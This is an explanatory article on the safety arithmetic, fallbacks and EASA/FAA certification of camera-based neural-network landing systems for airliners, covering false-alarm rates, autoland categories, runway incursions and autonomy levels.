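Suppose, with invented numbers, that a landing system makes one false takeover request per 1,000 approaches and fails once per 100,000. Even if it detects every failure, 100,000 approaches will produce on average 100 false requests and one real one, so about 99% of requests will be false.

A pilot who flies 300 approaches a year would get a false request about every three years, or nine in a 30-year career, with only a 9% chance of ever getting a real one. The pilot would learn to expect every request to be false, and checking it before acting could take several seconds. If the response time rises from five seconds to ten, the lowest height at which a request is useful rises from 100 feet to 160.

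The best remedy is a rule that the pilot must go around after any takeover request below a certain height, even if the request seems unjustified. The pilot can then fly a practised manoeuvre without having to diagnose anything. Airliners already go around on roughly one to three approaches in 1,000, so one more is noticeable but tolerable.

Making the monitor less sensitive is a worse remedy. Suppose it scores each approach, and the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 on good approaches and 4 when the camera system has failed. An alarm threshold of 3.09 gives one false request per 1,000 good approaches and misses 18% of failures. Raising the threshold to 4.26 cuts false requests to one per 100,000, but the monitor then misses 60% of failures, and about 70% of its requests are still false. To improve both rates, engineers need a monitor that distinguishes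 failures from good approaches more clearly. If the average score after a failure were 8, the higher threshold would miss about one failure in 10,000.

### How much a crew is worth

In *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications*, Thys, Macabiau and colleagues calculate how often such alarms and misses may occur. Their system guides an airliner by satellite and switches to a camera if the satellite signal fails. It covers only the approach, down to the height at which the pilot must see the runway.

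They start from a limit of one lost aircraft per 100 million approaches. Assuming ten incidents for every accident, they allow 10⁻⁷ incidents per approach and split this equally between guidance that disappears and guidance that misleads. Then they allow for the crew, who can often prevent an incident from becoming worse:

| Guidance failure | Share of the risk | Credit for the crew | Limit per approach |
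|---|---|---|---|
| Disappears | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | × 2,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Misleads | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | × 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

A crew can often continue by eye if its guidance disappears in the last seconds, but it may follow guidance that is false. By these figures, the crew is nearly 300 times more useful against lost guidance than against false guidance. If nobody could take over, both credits would fall to one, and the limit for lost guidance would become 2,000 times stricter.

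The camera doesn't have to be available all the time. Thys and colleagues assume that weather makes it unusable on 5% of approaches and allow false alarms to disable it on another 3%, for a total of 8%. If the satellite signal fails independently on one approach in 1,000, both sources are unavailable on 8 in 100,000. Without the camera, the satellite signal would have to fail 12.5 times less often to match that rate.

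The limit on missed failures is much tighter. Undetected camera faults can cause misleading guidance on no more than 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ of approaches. (The article prints the exponent as −8, but its two shares add up to the stated total only if it is −7.) If camera faults occur on 1.6 approaches in 10,000, the monitor can miss no more than one in 1,000 of them. The runway monitors that Dario and colleagues tested accepted about half of the wrong results. Those monitors judged single images rather than whole approaches, but the gap is still very large.

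The assumed fault rate is also weakly supported, because cameras lack the decades of service records that satellite navigation has. If faults occurred on one approach in 100, the monitor would be allowed to miss only about one in 60,000 of them.

### Four fallbacks

| Fallback | What it needs | Lowest height | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot takeover | A ready pilot who can see the runway | 75 to 160 feet | Slow, and slower after many false alarms |
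| Automatic go-around | Engine power, airspeed, attitude and a clear path ahead | About 40 feet without touching the runway | Only postpones the landing |
| Second independent sensor | Another accurate source of position | Touchdown | A disagreement may not show which source is wrong |
| Redundant channels | Duplicate cameras, computers and power supplies | Touchdown | Identical channels can make the same mistake |

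An automatic go-around is the best default at low height because climbing straight ahead doesn't require the runway's position. A go-around started below 40 feet can still be safe if the aircraft is over the runway, since a brief touch of the wheels does little harm.

A camera-based system's go-around logic has to cover the case where the wheels touch the runway. In Dubai in 2016, the crew of an Emirates Boeing 777 tried to go around after the wheels had touched down. The go-around switches no longer worked with the aircraft on the ground, the engines stayed at idle, and the aircraft sank back onto the runway and burned. Everyone on board escaped, but a firefighter died.

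After a go-around, the aircraft still has to land somewhere. If fog blocked the camera's view, a second attempt at the same airport will probably fail too, so the aircraft needs enough fuel to reach a place with better weather or another landing aid.

A second sensor could let the aircraft finish its first approach. Thys and colleagues run the satellite and camera calculations separately because blending them would let camera faults corrupt the satellite-based position. The main drawback of their design is that it doesn't tell the crew which source is in use. It should, because a crew flying on the camera has already lost the satellite signal and needs to be ready to go around.

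### What instrument autoland already requires

Certified autoland combines these fallbacks according to height. On an instrument approach, the decision height is the height at which the pilot must go around unless they can see the runway or its lights. It is at least 200 feet for Category I and at least 100 feet for Category II. Category III allows a decision height below 100 feet, or none.

Engineers call an autoland system fail-passive if a failure ends the automatic landing but leaves the aircraft in trim and on its path, and the pilot then takes over. Such systems often have a decision height of 50 feet, about four seconds from the runway at a descent rate of 12.4 feet per second. This is below the 75-foot limit for a takeover, but the aircraft is still lined up and the pilot has already seen the runway, so even a slow response will probably end in a hard landing rather than a crash.

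A fail-operational system can complete the landing after a single failure. It has an alert height, typically 100 or 200 feet. If a redundant part fails above that height, the crew goes around. If it fails below that height, the aircraft lands on the remaining channels, so nobody has to take over in the last few seconds.

A camera system that mistakes another runway for its own is neither fail-passive nor fail-operational, because it keeps steering towards the wrong runway. To meet the autoland standard, it would need to pass a strict check at a set height. Any doubt about the runway's identity or the aircraft's position above that height would lead to a go-around, and no single failure below it could be allowed to require a person to take over. It helps that the camera's distance errors shrink as the runway grows in the image.

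Autoland also relies on equipment beside the runway, which checks the Category III radio beam and shuts it off within about two seconds if it drifts. A camera has no such outside check, so detecting its errors depends entirely on the onboard monitor.

### A monitor with different blind spots

One way to monitor a neural network is to run several networks and raise an alarm when they disagree. Valentin and colleagues warn that this can miss a failure, because networks trained on the same pictures may all have learned the same wrong cue.

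As with the layers against collision, a second check helps much less if it tends to miss the same failures as the first. If each check misses one failure in 100 and half of those misses come from a shared cause, both checks miss about one failure in 200, which is five times a limit of one in 1,000.

A radio altimeter, which measures height with radio waves, doesn't depend on light or training images, so it is a better second check on height than another neural network. But it can't identify the runway. That requires a satellite position, a radio beam or a distinctive feature on the ground.

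In *Integrating Vision Systems and STPA for Robust Landing and Take-Off*, Banik, Kim and colleagues (2024) analysed a drone that finds its landing pad by a printed pattern. A neighbouring pattern of a different size could give the drone the wrong position, much as a smaller runway can for an airliner. The researchers recommend several markers per pad, a unique identity for each pad and a second measurement of altitude, but they have yet to test these measures.

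### Is the runway clear?

A pilot on approach has to watch for hazards as well as steer. On 4 February 2023, a FedEx Boeing 767 was making a Category III approach in fog at Austin, Texas, when a controller cleared a Southwest Boeing 737 to take off from the same runway. Even a perfect autoland would have put the 767 down on an occupied runway, but the FedEx crew spotted the other aircraft through the fog and climbed away, passing within 200 feet of it.

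People miss such obstacles too. At Tokyo's Haneda airport on 2 January 2024, a Japan Airlines Airbus A350 hit a coast guard aircraft that had stopped on the runway while the airliner was landing at night. Five of the six people on the smaller aircraft died, and all 379 on the airliner escaped.

A network that finds runway corners can locate them correctly even when an aircraft is parked on the runway, so replacing the pilot requires a separate detector for aircraft, vehicles, animals and debris. At a height of 200 feet, the touchdown point is about 1,160 metres away. With the example camera from the previous section, a vehicle two metres wide covers fewer than five pixels at that distance. The detector also needs a low false alarm rate, because its false alarms would cause go-arounds too.

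### EASA's levels of authority

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority people give them. This table combines the levels in its March 2024 concept paper with Level 0 from an EASA conference paper (2026).

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Makes all decisions without using the system directly |
| 1A | Adds to what the person perceives | Decides and acts |
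| 1B | Helps the person choose between options | Decides and acts |
| 2A | Carries out tasks under a fixed division of work | Oversees it and can override at any time |
| 2B | Shares a goal with the person, and tasks can change hands | Oversees it and can override at any time |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Safeguards it from a distance |
| 3B | Decides and acts unsupervised | Has no part in the operation |

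If the pilot can't respond in time below 75 feet, a camera that steers while the pilot watches is effectively at Level 3 for the last six seconds, although it looks like Level 2A. The pilot's right to override at any time is of little use in those seconds. EASA says that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations.

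The person's role also determines how thoroughly engineers must check the software. They assign a design assurance level from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. Dmitriev and colleagues' sign reader uses the same neural network in three roles, but they give it level D if it only reads signs aloud to the pilot, C if it can brake but the pilot can override it, and B or A if it steers the aircraft by itself.

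Under the 2024 concept paper, EASA will initially not accept learned components at level A or B. Engineers can sometimes give redundant parts a lower level, but EASA doesn't allow this inside a learned component. It would therefore reject a camera-landing network whose errors could crash an airliner, unless something outside the network reliably kept those errors from reaching the controls.

### Learning assurance

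Ordinary software assurance traces each line of code to a written requirement, which doesn't work for a neural network because its behaviour comes from training data. EASA's substitute, learning assurance, is a set of planned steps to show that engineers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements, works on new data and tolerates disturbances.

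*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, sets out the process for developing a neural network. Engineers write requirements, collect data that represent the operating conditions, train the network and test it on data they set aside. They then transfer the network to the aircraft's computer and test it again, because the transfer can change its results. A separate check confirms that they used the right data throughout.

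For a landing camera, the data would need to include low sun, wet runways, snow, parallel runways and airports not used in training. Even then, the test results apply only to similar images, so Cima and colleagues consider it essential to monitor the inputs. The 2024 guidance covers only networks that do not keep learning after approval.

None of this is binding yet. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules to bring aviation into line with the European Union's AI Act. They set general standards for data-driven systems at Levels 1 and 2. Ryan reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular fields of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* said it would come in 2026.

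Level 3 is further off. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that extends to operations in which the person is remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August. According to Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, the agency had planned final rules for Levels 1 and 2 by 2026 and for Level 3 by 2028. The 2026 date now looks unrealistic.

### The FAA's approach

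The FAA has no equivalent set of levels for AI. Its 2025 framework applies to all automation, whether or not it uses machine learning, and sets out principles for approving each task under existing regulations where possible. The amount of evidence required depends on how much risk is acceptable for the operation, so a small private aircraft may face lighter requirements than an airliner. The FAA's separate 2024 AI roadmap distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service.

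Under the framework's definition, a camera-based landing system stops being supervised automation once the aircraft is too low for the pilot to take over, even if the pilot is still watching. The FAA admits that traditional failure analysis doesn't account for variation in how pilots behave, which makes a single assumed response time hard to defend.

EASA uses the term "human-AI teaming", while the FAA wants designers to avoid words like "teaming" and "assistant" because they can give pilots a false idea of what a system can do. The FAA has the better argument for landing, where a pilot needs to know exactly which failures the system can't detect.

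### What has approval in late 2026

Regulators already give operational credit to cameras when a pilot interprets the picture. This credit lets a crew use the equipment to do something they otherwise couldn't, such as continue an approach in worse visibility. An enhanced flight vision system, for example, shows an infrared or similar image on a transparent display in front of the pilot. Under US rules, trained crews can use it in place of natural vision below the decision height, either down to 100 feet or all the way to the runway, depending on the equipment and authorisation.

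That credit doesn't extend to a neural network that calculates the aircraft's position and steers. Many airliners have cameras that help crews during approach and taxiing, but Thys and colleagues write that these rarely bring operational credit. Garmin's Autoland is approved to land without a pilot, but it navigates by satellite. Airbus's camera landings in 2020 were test flights, which are not approval for airline service.

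Individual systems can be approved before general rules exist. According to EASA's 2023 roadmap, the agency was already applying its guidance to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one design. Functions that advise the pilot are the easiest to approve, since the pilot can ignore them.

An emergency landing system could be another early use. Suppose that on one flight in 100 million, a pilot is incapacitated and satellite navigation also fails, and that the camera system crashes one in 100 of these emergency landings. That adds one crash per ten billion flights, while the other 99 of every 100 aircraft in such emergencies land safely. If the same system landed every flight, it would crash one landing in 100. An emergency system would still need strong protection against switching itself on when the pilots are well.
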